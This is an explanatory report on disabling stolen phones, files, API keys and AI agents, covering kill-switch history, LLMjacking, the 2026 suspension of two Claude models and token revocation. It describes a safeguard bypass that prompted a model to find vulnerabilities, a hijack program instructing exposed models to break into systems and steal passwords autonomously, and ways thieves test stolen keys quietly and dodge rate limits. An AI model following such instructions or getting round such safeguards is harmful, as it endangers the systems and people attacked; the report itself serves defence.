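A recovered phone may stay unusable until its owner has each lock removed by whoever controls it. The inspector can end Lost Mode on the phone and clear the activation lock with the Apple login. The network operator that put the phone on the shared block list should remove it only after confirming that the legitimate user reported its recovery, and the other operators should then unblock it within an hour. If the insurer also listed the phone, it stays on the list until the insurer withdraws its entry. In India, the owner first tells the police that the phone has been found and then files an unblocking form. If the police requested the block, the owner must go back to them instead of filing the form.

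An owner who has forgotten the login needs the maker's help. Apple considers requests from owners to remove an activation lock if they can prove that they bought the phone, for example with a receipt. Someone who paid a stranger in cash may not have that proof.

The police sometimes have a phone but don't know who owns it. Conway told MPs that officers need phones to display the IMEI again, so that an officer who stops a suspect could identify the phone in the street and trace the victim.

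### People the system fails

Second-hand buyers can check a phone before paying for it. India's government answers queries by text message, and American buyers can use CTIA's Stolen Phone Checker. CTIA explains that a green result means only that no carrier had reported the phone at the time of the query, so the buyer can still end up with a blocked phone if the seller reports it stolen a week later. The GSMA advises the buyer's operator to send the buyer back to the seller except in unusual cases, which is little help if the seller can't be found. The blocklist also doesn't cover activation locks, which Apple records separately. A careful buyer therefore asks the seller to sign out of the phone and watches it complete setup before paying.

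People who inherit a phone often don't have its password. Apple customers can name a legacy contact, who can request access to their data and have the activation lock removed after they die. Families without one have to send Apple documents, and in some countries a court order. Even then, Apple can't remove an unknown passcode without erasing the phone, so the family may lose the photographs on it.

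Recyclers receive phones from people who forgot to sign out. Such a phone may be on no blocklist and still be locked to its donor, whom the recycler may have no way to contact. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, told the committee that since iOS 18 Apple has also tied some components to the owner's account, and that these work less well in another phone. This makes both stolen and donated phones less valuable for parts.

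An owner can also lose service because of somebody else's false report. Chen and colleagues bought a new Samsung phone, reported it lost while it was still in its sealed box, and found that it couldn't connect. They also blocked the mobile backup line of a home alarm this way, so its alerts stopped reaching the homeowner. Each block cost them $4 or less. The carriers had wrongly treated recent activity on the reporter's account as evidence of ownership. Victims receive no notice, and to restore service they usually need proof of identity and a receipt that shows the IMEI. If the false report came through a different carrier, the case may have to go to the GSMA, which takes longer.

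These results are relevant to a dispute between London's police and Apple and Google. Since October 2023 the police had been asking the companies to refuse cloud services to any phone that its owner reports stolen. Because those services are worldwide, the block would also work in countries whose operators ignore the blocklist. The companies worried about abuse, and by June 2025 they had not agreed. Scates replied that Vodafone saw no significant abuse of the existing network block and that a company could always reverse a mistaken block.

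Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often people file false reports, so Vodafone may be right that they are rare. However, a carrier that can't tell a false report from a true one would have trouble counting them, and a worldwide block would make each false report more damaging. The researchers propose that carriers check the government ID of anyone reporting a phone, send doubtful cases to a shop, and mark each shared entry to show whether anyone verified the reporter. The police proposal would be much safer with those checks, though the checks would slow down honest victims, as India's procedure does.

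### What the procedure assumes

The procedure depends on a phone being one object, so that once it is returned, the thief can no longer use it. It also requires a number unique to that phone, a register that records the number's status, and a gatekeeper, such as a mobile network or Apple's activation server, that checks the register before the phone will work properly. A copied IMEI no longer identifies a single phone, and a foreign network that ignores the register will not block a phone listed there. The laptop that Marrable's engineer left on the train may have no IMEI, since devices that connect only by Wi-Fi lack one, in which case no mobile operator could block it.

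An object also has to be on the register before anyone loses it. Trustonic, a company that locks phones for operators, retailers and lenders in 35 countries, loads the phones' IMEIs into its system before they reach customers. Its chief executive, Dion Price, told MPs that the company can lock such a phone within 30 seconds of a request, but that it has to capture each phone the first time someone turns it on.

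The crack-finding weights, now in at least two places, meet none of these conditions. Marrable could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, but its own copy would have the same fingerprint as the thief's, and the thief could change the fingerprint by altering one weight. A register of stolen models couldn't block the thief's copy either, because a computer can run the model without checking a register.

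## Reversible and permanent disabling

*Reversible disabling* is a lock or suspension that the rightful owner can undo. *Permanent disabling* destroys a device, file or key so that nobody can restore its use. If the phone stolen in London turns up, Marrable's inspector can have the lock and the operator's block lifted, but cannot reverse an erasure.

Whether disabling is reversible can depend on what the owner has kept. An owner who remembers the login can undo an activation lock, but the lock is close to permanent for one who has forgotten it and has no receipt.

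### From slowing to destroying

Owners and service providers have six main measures, which differ in how hard they are to undo. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act also grades its measures.

*Slowing* limits the thief's use without cutting off access. For example, the provider of Marrable's hosted model could cap the leaked API key at $200 a day. Marrable's own software uses the same key, so its inspection reports would come out late. The provider can remove the cap by changing a setting, as can Marrable if the account page allows it.

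*Suspending* stops a service entirely but keeps its accounts, settings and files. The 2026 suspension of two Claude models was an example. Only the operator can restart the service, though a customer can ask it to. Suspension is useful in the hours when nobody knows what has happened. Marrable could suspend its agent on Tuesday night, read through the orders it had placed, and restart it with a new login on Wednesday.

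*Locking* disables the item itself until someone proves a right to it. GSMA's *Anti-Theft Device Feature Requirements* (2016) requires that owners be able to restore a disabled phone, because people misplace phones far more often than thieves steal them. Only the party that disabled the phone should be able to restore it. If an operator locks a crate of phones stolen on the way to its shops, someone who later buys one cannot unlock it, even if they bought it honestly.

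*Erasing data* can be undone only by restoring a backup, and anything added since the last backup is lost. The GSMA requires that owners be able to make a phone's data inaccessible remotely, but treats the backup service as optional. Erasing does little to hinder a thief who wants to resell the handset, so a measure that is harder to undo is not always worse for the thief.

*Destroying the only decryption key* makes an encrypted file unreadable without changing the file. Encryption scrambles data with a secret number, called a key, and only that key unscrambles it. A key of 256 binary digits has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion every second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all. Deleting the key takes a moment, even if the file is 40 gigabytes, and makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies the owner has forgotten.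 An iPhone's erase command discards the keys and leaves the scrambled data behind.

Deleting the key to a model's encrypted weights disables the model permanently unless someone, possibly the thief, has another copy of the key. Suppose Marrable had encrypted the weights of its crack-finding model, and the intruder had taken both the weights and the key. If Marrable then deleted its own key, only the intruder could run the model.

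*Destroying hardware*, for example by shredding a drive or crushing a chip, means the owner has to replace it. This normally requires physical access, so the owner usually can't do it after a theft. Rockets are an exception because their designers install explosives for this purpose, an option phone makers don't have. In 1986, a range-safety officer remotely destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's stray boosters.

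### The hard switch and the soft switch

Prosecutors first asked for permanent disabling. In June 2013, George Gascón in San Francisco and Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, launched the Secure Our Smartphones campaign. They wanted a switch that would give a stolen phone "the value of a paperweight" on any network in the world, even if the phone was turned off or its SIM card was removed. Tom's Guide's *Smartphone Kill Switch* called this a "hard" kill switch, as opposed to a "soft" one, which makes the phone useless to everyone except its rightful owner.

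CTIA argued against permanent switches in a filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) the same month, Computerworld reported. Such a switch needs a message to trigger it, perhaps a special text, and CTIA said the format could not stay secret because every operator would know it. An attacker could then send the message to consecutive phone numbers and disable phones in bulk, including those of police and defence officials. Victims could not call the emergency services. CTIA added that an owner who recovered a phone would be unable to use it.

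The industry had money at stake. According to SB 962, as Senator Leno introduced it in the California Senate (2014), the four largest carriers had an estimated $7.8 billion in income from loss and theft insurance in 2013. Gascón said leaked e-mails showed carriers rejecting a Samsung anti-theft feature to protect that income, but according to Tom's Guide he never produced them. Whatever CTIA's motives, its point about bulk attacks is a strong objection to a single message that works on every phone, but a weaker one to a design that checks who sent the command.

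In November 2013 the attorneys general of 31 states and territories wrote to Google, Microsoft, Motorola and Samsung (State Attorneys General, 2013). They understood that South Korea already required phones to have a switch that could disable them permanently, and they asked what the companies could do if one country had mandated "a more robust response". Their evidence for the Korean rule was an article on the phone website PhoneArena.

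SB 962 changed in the opposite direction, toward reversible disabling. In February 2014, the bill required a phone's main functions to stop working when the phone was out of its rightful owner's possession, but it didn't say whether the owner could restore them. The version before the California Senate on May 5 required the lock to be reversible. Tom's Guide found that Minnesota's bill and the main federal bill had also adopted reversible locks. Gascón, who a year earlier had asked for stolen phones to be turned into paperweights, sponsored the California bill.

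The California Assembly Committee on Business, Professions and Consumer Protection's *Bill Analysis* (2014) briefly justifies reversibility by noting that an owner may later recover the phone. Practicality probably mattered too. Apple and Samsung were already selling phones with soft locks, so the bill asked other makers to match something that existed. Nobody had shown that a hard switch would work. Tom's Guide argued that only physical damage disables a phone for good, since a thief could probably load new software onto a phone disabled any other way. A hard switch would probably also need a command to reach the phone, which an activation lock does not require.

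Supporters of the soft switch could point to car stereos. Many factory-fitted ones need a code after the battery is disconnected, and by 2014 car stereo thefts had fallen to half their early-1990s level. Some of that fall came from better factory stereos, which left fewer expensive replacements to steal. Tom's Guide also pointed out that if the owner can reverse a lock, a thief may learn to reverse it too.

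Federal regulators took the same position that December. An FCC panel presented a report on phone theft. The FCC's *Comments Sought on Technological Advisory Council Report on Mobile Device Theft Prevention* (2014) describes the panel's members as more than 30 people from industry, the police, insurance, recycling and consumer groups. The panel praised Apple's Activation Lock as a model deterrent, according to AppleInsider's *FCC panel issues recommendations on smartphone theft prevention, cites Apple's Activation Lock*. At about the same time, FCC chairman Tom Wheeler wrote to five carriers asking them to have "lock/wipe/restore" functions working by default on all devices by the end of March 2015, according to eWeek's *FCC Asks Wireless Carriers to Help Cut Smartphone Thefts by Q1 2015*.

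### When destroying pays

The choice between a lock and destruction depends on two risks, which can be compared with simple arithmetic. The following calculation is an original illustration with invented values, not a published rule.

Let *r* be the chance that the item comes back, or that the report was a mistake, and *V* the item's value to its owner. Let *q* be the chance that a thief defeats a reversible lock, and *H* the harm if that happens. Permanent disabling costs the owner *V* whenever the item would have come back, which averages *rV*. A lock costs *H* whenever the item is really gone and the thief gets past the lock, which averages (1 − *r*)*qH*. If no thief can defeat permanent disabling, it pays when

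(1 − *r*)*qH* > *rV*.

Suppose a phone is worth $600 to its owner and has a 10% chance of being returned. If it isn't returned, there is a 5% chance that the thief beats the lock and causes $300 of harm. The expected harm from using a reversible lock is 0.9 × 0.05 × $300, or $13.50. The expected loss from permanently disabling the phone is 0.1 × $600, or $60, so the lock is much the better choice.

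With the other values unchanged, the hard switch becomes the better choice once thieves defeat more than about 22% of locks. By Sir Mark Rowley's figures for London, 80% of stolen phones were once coming back into use, which would have made the left side $216, well above $60. After Apple changed its default, the figure was 20%, which makes the left side $54, so the lock is slightly better. Not every phone that came back into use had been locked, so the 80% overstates how often thieves beat the lock. A weak lock is still a fair reason to prefer the hard switch, but the obvious remedy is to strengthen the lock.

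The case for destruction is strongest after a confirmed street theft in a city where stolen phones are exported. If *r* is London's recovery rate of 2.4% and *q* is 20%, the left side is about $59 and the right side about $14. But an owner who has just noticed a phone is missing seldom knows whether it was stolen or misplaced, and the 2.4% covers only recorded thefts.

Locking a lost phone gives the owner time to find out whether it will be returned. The owner can lock it today and permanently disable it in a month, when its return is less likely, but permanent disabling can't be undone. During that month, a thief may do harm with the phone, or it may go offline and never receive the second command.

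*r* should also include false alarms. Samsung shipped the Galaxy Note 3 in 2013 with a reactivation lock on by default, and many owners who didn't know about it locked themselves out. Samsung then released a patch that turned the lock off by default. With a hard switch, those owners would have needed new phones.

Whether a switch is reversible or permanent can change *r*. The GSMA requires a disabled phone to display its IMEI and recommends that it also display a message to whoever is holding it. Both help return the phone to its owner, but a phone with burnt-out circuits could display neither.

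Data and hardware need separate calculations. Suppose the laptop that Marrable's engineer left on the train holds clients' files, and a leak would cost the company $20,000. With the same *r* and *q*, the left side rises to $900. If the engineer backed up the files the night before, losing them would cost perhaps $40 in repeated work, so the right side is $4. Marrable should erase the files but only lock the laptop.

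Assuming that nobody can defeat permanent disabling overstates its benefit. If thieves could revive some share *p* of dead phones, the gain from destruction would fall to (1 − *r*)(*q* − *p*)*H*. Thieves can also sell a dead phone for parts. RCR Wireless' *Does the kill switch work?* reported that police in Austin and Seattle were still seeing about as many iPhone thefts a month as in September 2013. It offered two possible explanations, the trade in parts and the fact that many owners had not turned the lock on. A hard switch with the same default would not have fixed the second problem either.

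*V* is zero for a thief's copy of a file. Marrable still has its crack-finding weights, so it would lose nothing by destroying the intruder's copy, and any positive harm from that copy would justify destroying it. But destroying only that copy is difficult. A self-destruct routine built into the file would also be in Marrable's copy, and a mistake could erase the model its inspectors use every day.

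Mistakes of that kind have happened with software. Microsoft released Windows Vista with a feature that reduced its functions on copies identified as pirated. The feature misidentified some genuine copies, their owners complained, and Microsoft dropped it. A pirated copy was worth nothing to Microsoft, but a customer with a misidentified genuine copy lost the use of a computer. An owner who sets *V* at zero is therefore assuming that the copy is really in a thief's hands.

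### Hostile use of the switch

Some false alarms are deliberate. In August 2015, researchers from the security company Palo Alto Networks and WeiPhone, a Chinese forum for Apple users, discovered KeyRaider, a malicious program that infected only jailbroken iPhones, whose owners had removed Apple's limits on what software they could install. It had spread from a Chinese website to 18 countries and is believed to have stolen the Apple logins of more than 225,000 people.

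The operators of the KeyRaider malware could lock a victim's phone and demand a ransom to unlock it. Palo Alto Networks found that the malware could make a phone reject even the correct passcode, so the owner could not undo the lock by entering it. The operators had both the owner's login and control of the phone's software.

The criminals could demand a ransom because they were able to unlock the phones again. A permanent switch would have suited sabotage better than extortion and done more damage. If each of the 225,000 accounts had controlled one $600 phone, the criminals could have destroyed $135 million worth of phones. Victims of a reversible lock at least have a chance of regaining use of their phones, through the maker if not through the criminals.

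The GSMA's security group advised against building a central means of disabling phones into mobile networks because it considered such a tool very dangerous. It proposed instead that each owner have a command that works only on their own phone. Manufacturers could build the feature in different ways, so a single flaw would be unlikely to disable every brand at once. The phone and the server must authenticate each other before a command takes effect, and the server must log every request.

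Those rules do not remove the risk, because somebody still has to guard the servers. The GSMA drew on experience with SIM locks, which tie a phone to one operator. Insiders and outside attackers had both broken into the databases of unlocking codes and sold the codes. KeyRaider instead stole directly from owners' phones, so even the best-guarded server would not have helped.

Makers and dealers can also keep the ability to disable a machine remotely, and in one well-known case this worked against thieves. In the spring of 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. CNN reported that May, citing an unnamed Ukrainian businessman in the area, that they had taken 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. The machines' satellite trackers showed some of them travelling by lorry to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away. When the thieves tried to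 start the combine harvesters, they found that someone had locked them remotely. It is unclear whether the dealer or John Deere sent the command.

The lock stopped the thieves from using the harvesters in the fields, but the dealer did not get them back. CNN's source believed that the thieves had found consultants in Russia to bypass the lock, and pointed out that they could still sell the machines for parts. The dealer lost nothing by locking the harvesters, since it could have unlocked them if they had been returned.

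In Melitopol, the dealership and the maker both wanted the stolen harvesters locked. But the system that locked them in Chechnya could presumably also lock the harvester of a farmer in Iowa who is disputing a bill with the maker, much as Trustonic already locks phones for lenders. If the GSMA's rule that only the party that disabled a device may restore it applied to harvesters, the farmer would have to persuade the maker or a court to have the machine unlocked.

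## Cutting off access to a hosted model

Someone who steals access to a hosted model gets only a credential, and the model's owner can refuse each request at several points. A thief with a locked harvester has the machine itself and can look for someone to bypass the lock.

### Following one request

Suppose Marrable's software sends an inspector's notes to the hosted model and asks for a draft report. The provider's server checks the API key attached to the request and, if Marrable has cancelled it, returns an error without running the model. Cancelling a key is the narrowest way to cut somebody off, since the company's other keys keep working.

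The server matches a valid key to an account. If the provider has suspended that account for abuse or an unpaid bill, every key on it fails. A large customer often has an account for each department, and the provider can close them all to stop serving that customer. It can also block a whole country, based on the billing address or the request's network address. People can disguise a network address, so a regional block stops ordinary users more reliably than determined ones.

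The server also checks whether the account may use the requested model and whether it has exceeded a limit on requests or spending. The provider can withdraw one model from everyone at this step and leave its other models running.

A request can pass all these checks and still be too dangerous to answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that inspect an exchange as it happens and block it if it looks harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the company notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Providers run the checks in different orders, and no check can retract an answer that has already been sent.

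All of these checks except the classifier also let through a stranger who has Marrable's key. If the provider suspends the account to stop the stranger, Marrable's inspection reports stop too.

### The trade in stolen access

The security company Sysdig says it coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* The thieves Sysdig observed then mostly wanted free use of a model, but they have since built a resale business.

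*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's researchers saw one group break into companies and another run "LLM Mixers", which pool the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. A mixer called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate plan costs $100 to $250. The researchers think it can make a profit only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers used a victim's keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

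Jet Night has announced several outages to its subscribers, probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked the keys. Revocation therefore hurts the resellers, but the service came back each time, presumably with somebody else's keys.

Thieves often test a key before using it. One group collected API keys from public code repositories and checked each with a request too small to trigger the victim's alerts. A thief could have tested Marrable's leaked key the same way before lunch without anyone noticing.

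More often the thief starts with a login to the victim's cloud account, which is more useful than an API key because it may let the thief change settings. In several of Mandiant's cases, the intruders turned on AI services that the victim had switched off, so a company can receive a very large bill for a model it has never used.

Limits on the number of requests help, though they can act late. In May 2026 an intruder tracked by the security company CrowdStrike sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling slowed the traffic (Shivam, 2026, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*). Many of the requests seemed to come from the intruder's own customers. Another group got around limits by continually creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud (TechRadar, *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*).

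The company whose credentials leaked usually pays for the unauthorized use, according to PYMNTS's *The CFO's Guide to LLMjacking*. Nothing malfunctioned on the provider's side, because each request came with a valid credential and the provider processed it.

### Servers with no lock at all

If a company runs an open-weight model on its own server and leaves it open to the internet without a password, anyone who finds the address can use the model without stealing a key. Researchers have catalogued about 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting such models, in more than 130 countries, according to Sysdig (2026).

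Strangers find these servers quickly. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment in which a researcher put a decoy model server online. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, listed it within three hours. An hour later, the server was receiving requests meant to find out what it could do.

Symantec, another security company, ran a similar decoy, or *honeypot*, in 2026. By the time Symantec published its report on October 21, the decoy had received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Most of these were reconnaissance, attempts with stolen keys, or searches for exposed configuration files, so the total is not a count of thefts. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*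 notes that Symantec did not give the number of attackers or real victims. Some of the traffic may have had little to do with AI. In the experiment Kaspersky describes, only 23% of about 113,000 requests in a month were attempts to find AI systems to examine or exploit.

The operators of an attack program sent Symantec's honeypot their complete instructions, expecting a working model to carry them out. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes instructions for the model to scan for new targets, break into common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The model could use about 74 tools and take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. The honeypot ran none of this, so the instructions are good evidence of what the operators wanted but not of how well the program worked.

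Using a stranger's server also protects such operators from bans by a hosted model's provider. A company that runs its own model has to watch for abuse itself, as Marrable does for its crack-finding server. The company can keep strangers out by requiring a password or taking the server off the public internet.

### How long a leaked key keeps working

Leaked keys often keep working for years. GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested secrets of all kinds that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. It also counted 1,275,105 secrets for AI services that appeared in public code on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before.

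Newer leaks were only somewhat more likely to still work. GitGuardian found that 66% of secrets leaked in 2023 were still valid, compared with 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. If owners treat leaks from different years alike, most of those who ever cancel a key do so in the first year, and the rest seem to forget about it or deliberately leave it active. GitGuardian says companies fear breaking their own software, since any program still using the old key stops working when the key is canceled. These percentages cover passwords and tokens for all kinds of services, so the rate for AI keys could be different.

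A provider can shorten the interval by looking for leaks itself. Google told The Hacker News (2026) that it detects leaked keys and blocks them when someone tries to use them on the Gemini API, its AI model service. Shortly before, a Reddit user who normally spent $180 a month had reported $82,314 in charges on a stolen Google Cloud key over two days in February. This is one person's account, but it suggests that automatic blocking may miss a key or catch it too late, so Marrable shouldn't rely on its provider to notice first.

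### Recovering from a stolen key

Marrable should cancel the leaked key as soon as it learns of the leak, without waiting for a replacement. Its reports will come out late, but that will do a small firm very little harm. At the Jet Night supplier's rate, each minute of delay would cost about $2,000.

It then issues a new key and stores it outside the program's code. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told IT Brew that such keys should be short-lived and give access only to the model the customer needs. A key that expires after a day limits the harm from the next leak even if nobody notices it. The company should also set a spending cap. Allan Juma of the security firm ESET explains in ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (2026) that cloud platforms can warn customers about unusual spending, but only if they have set up the alerts.

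Marrable next needs to check its logs for the first request that wasn't its own. That request may be tiny, because thieves test keys. Sudden jumps in use and logins from places where the company has no staff are easier to spot. A thief with only a model key can usually do little except send requests. If the thief had a cloud login, Marrable must also look for keys and accounts that its staff didn't create. Intruders in Mandiant's cases left some behind to get back in, including an account disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. The thief may also have used the login to copy data, in which case some countries, including South Africa, require the company to notify a regulator and the people affected.

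Marrable can then dispute the bill. Before paying, it should write to the provider with the time of the leak, the time it cancelled the key, and log entries that separate its own requests from the stranger's. Contracts commonly make customers responsible for all use of their keys, so a refund often depends on the provider's goodwill. Marrable probably has a better case if it cancelled the key quickly and already had a cap in place than if the key stayed public for a month.

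### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models for all customers worldwide to comply with a US government order, not because the models had been stolen.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

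The order came on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He relied on a 2018 export-control law and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Specialists told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote use of a model on its owner's servers, so Lutnick may have lacked the authority to issue the order.

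Anthropic complied but disagreed. It said the bypass was narrow, and it later found in tests that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration's position was that the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

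The models were off within hours, while other Claude models kept working. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) logged Anthropic's status notice at 12:50 a.m. If that is Universal Time, as it appears to be, the notice came about three and a half hours after the order. Customers could also reach the models through cloud companies, so Anthropic had to ask those companies to help cut off access. According to Amazon's notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions.

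Americans lost access too, although the order did not apply to them. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models completely. It could block a key, an account or a country, but none of these identifies a user's nationality. A French engineer in Texas, for example, may share a company key with an American colleague. National Law Review (2026) adds that an employer could break such an order if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's requests to the model, even if that employee never logged in.

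Two weeks later, in a letter of June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list covered more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Anthropic's servers could enforce this rule because Anthropic only had to know which organisation an account belonged to, not the user's nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed off.

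The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on July 1, and the cloud companies followed. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations while Anthropic negotiated over access for others.

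Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, most of which Anthropic spent negotiating and training a new classifier to settle the matter. Once the government agreed, restarting the model took a day. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic admits that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Customers therefore got back a somewhat different service. BridgeMind, a group that tests models, reran its coding benchmarks and found that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. BridgeMind blamed the new safeguards for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. That fits Anthropic's description of the classifier, but other testers would need to repeat the benchmarks to confirm the size of the drop. The underlying model could be unchanged and still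 score lower if another model answered some of the questions.

The suspension also interrupted customers' work. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations that month, and many companies were using it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it took the best models away from defenders. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to find every program that called it and choose a substitute. National Law Review advised them to check first that the substitute complied with their own rules and their promises to clients.

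Individual subscribers had trouble getting refunds. Anthropic offered a partial refund to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between June 9 and June 14, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report. To get it, subscribers had to cancel before June 20 and lose access to the plan's other Claude models, according to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*. Some American users said they had cancelled in time and received nothing. Users in the European Union did better, because EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from a digital service without giving a reason.

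Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and used it to argue that the EU needs its own AI. Andrew Bloster of the software-security company Black Duck said in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that security chiefs had become wary of depending on models that a provider can withdraw worldwide. A company can reduce that dependence by keeping a second provider ready or by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

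## Revoking an AI agent's authority

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, any agent built on it lost the model that chose its next step. The agent's logins to mail, payment and purchasing systems, and any copies of those logins, would still have worked. To stop an agent completely, its owner has to withdraw every permission that other systems have given it and find out which actions it has already started.

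### What an agent holds

The agent login that Marrable lost gave access to the company's mail, calendar and purchasing systems. Suppose Marrable had put all three behind one *identity service*, which decides who may sign in to which systems.

The agent's *identity* is its entry in that service's directory. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends that the entry record the operator, the person who authorized the agent, the tools it may use and how long its permission lasts. Many agents have no entry and act under an employee's name instead. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this impersonation and recommends *delegated authority*, in which the agent proves that it is acting for someone but remains distinguishable from that person. If the stolen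 agent shared an employee's login, Marrable could not cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

The identity service gives the agent an *access token*, a credential that the agent attaches to each request and that expires after a set time, such as an hour. Some tasks take longer than that, so the agent may also hold a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. Anyone who copies the refresh token can make the same exchange.

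An agent can pass permissions to *sub-agents*, which do parts of its work, and it leaves *queued jobs* in other systems, such as an e-mail scheduled for Friday or an order awaiting confirmation. Cancelling the API key that connects the agent to its hosted model would stop the agent, but a thief who has the agent's login could still use it.

### Stopping, revoking, suspending and removing

Ending the agent's *process*, the running program, is the quickest measure and the easiest to reverse. It stops the agent from making new decisions on that computer, but a thief who has copied the login can still use it elsewhere.

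Revoking a token tells the issuer to stop honouring it. How well this works depends on the credential. Surapani and colleagues note that a fixed API key works until someone revokes it by hand. With OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use another service on a person's behalf, the effect of revocation depends on how each company has set it up. A revocation doesn't need to be reversible, because the issuer can make a new token.

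Suspending the identity stops the agent from getting any more tokens. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra, an administrator can disable an agent without deleting its record, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. The agent may still hold a token issued earlier, so Marrable should revoke its tokens as well. Entra gives each agent a human sponsor and, optionally, a technical owner. According to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a sponsor can disable the agent but cannot turn it back on. Microsoft allows an owner to do both. This split suits an emergency because it lets a manager with no technical training stop an agent at once and leaves the decision to restart it to someone who can check it.

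Permanently deleting an agent's identity is a poor emergency measure. Microsoft lets an administrator restore a deleted agent for 30 days, then erases it permanently. Companies often create many agents from one template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. Deleting the blueprint also deletes its agents, but the background task that does this may start hours or days later. If an administrator restores the blueprint after the task has run, they must also restore each agent separately. Surapani and colleagues propose adding a "retired" state between suspension and deletion, so that a company can end an agent's authority and keep its records.

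Microsoft also lets a company block every agent at once. It recommends first running the block in a mode that only reports what it would have stopped, because some of Microsoft's own products rely on agents and might fail.

### How long a stolen token keeps working

The *exposure window* is the time during which a thief can use a stolen token. It ends when the token expires or when the revocation reaches the service, whichever comes first:

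exposure window = the smaller of (remaining life of the token) and (time to notice + time to revoke + time to spread the news)

Suppose Marrable had noticed the theft on Tuesday. The thief copies a newly issued 60-minute token at 2:00 p.m. Staff notice after 20 minutes and take 5 more to revoke it. The revocation takes another 10 minutes to reach the purchasing system, which rejects the token from 2:35, so the thief has 35 minutes to use it.

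Marrable's mail system might instead check signed tokens without contacting the issuer, by verifying the issuer's signature and reading the expiry time. It would then accept the stolen token until 3:00, giving the thief the full 60 minutes. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), checking each token with the issuer makes revocation easier but slows every request by a trip across the network.

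A stolen refresh token increases both figures. The thief could exchange it for a new access token at 2:24, a minute before Marrable revokes everything, and the mail system would accept the new one until 3:24. If Marrable revokes only the access token, the thief can use the refresh token to get another.

| What the thief copied and what Marrable revoked | Service that receives the revocation | Service that never checks back |
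|---|---|---|
| Access token only; Marrable revokes it | 35 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Access and refresh tokens; Marrable revokes everything | 35 minutes | Almost 85 minutes |
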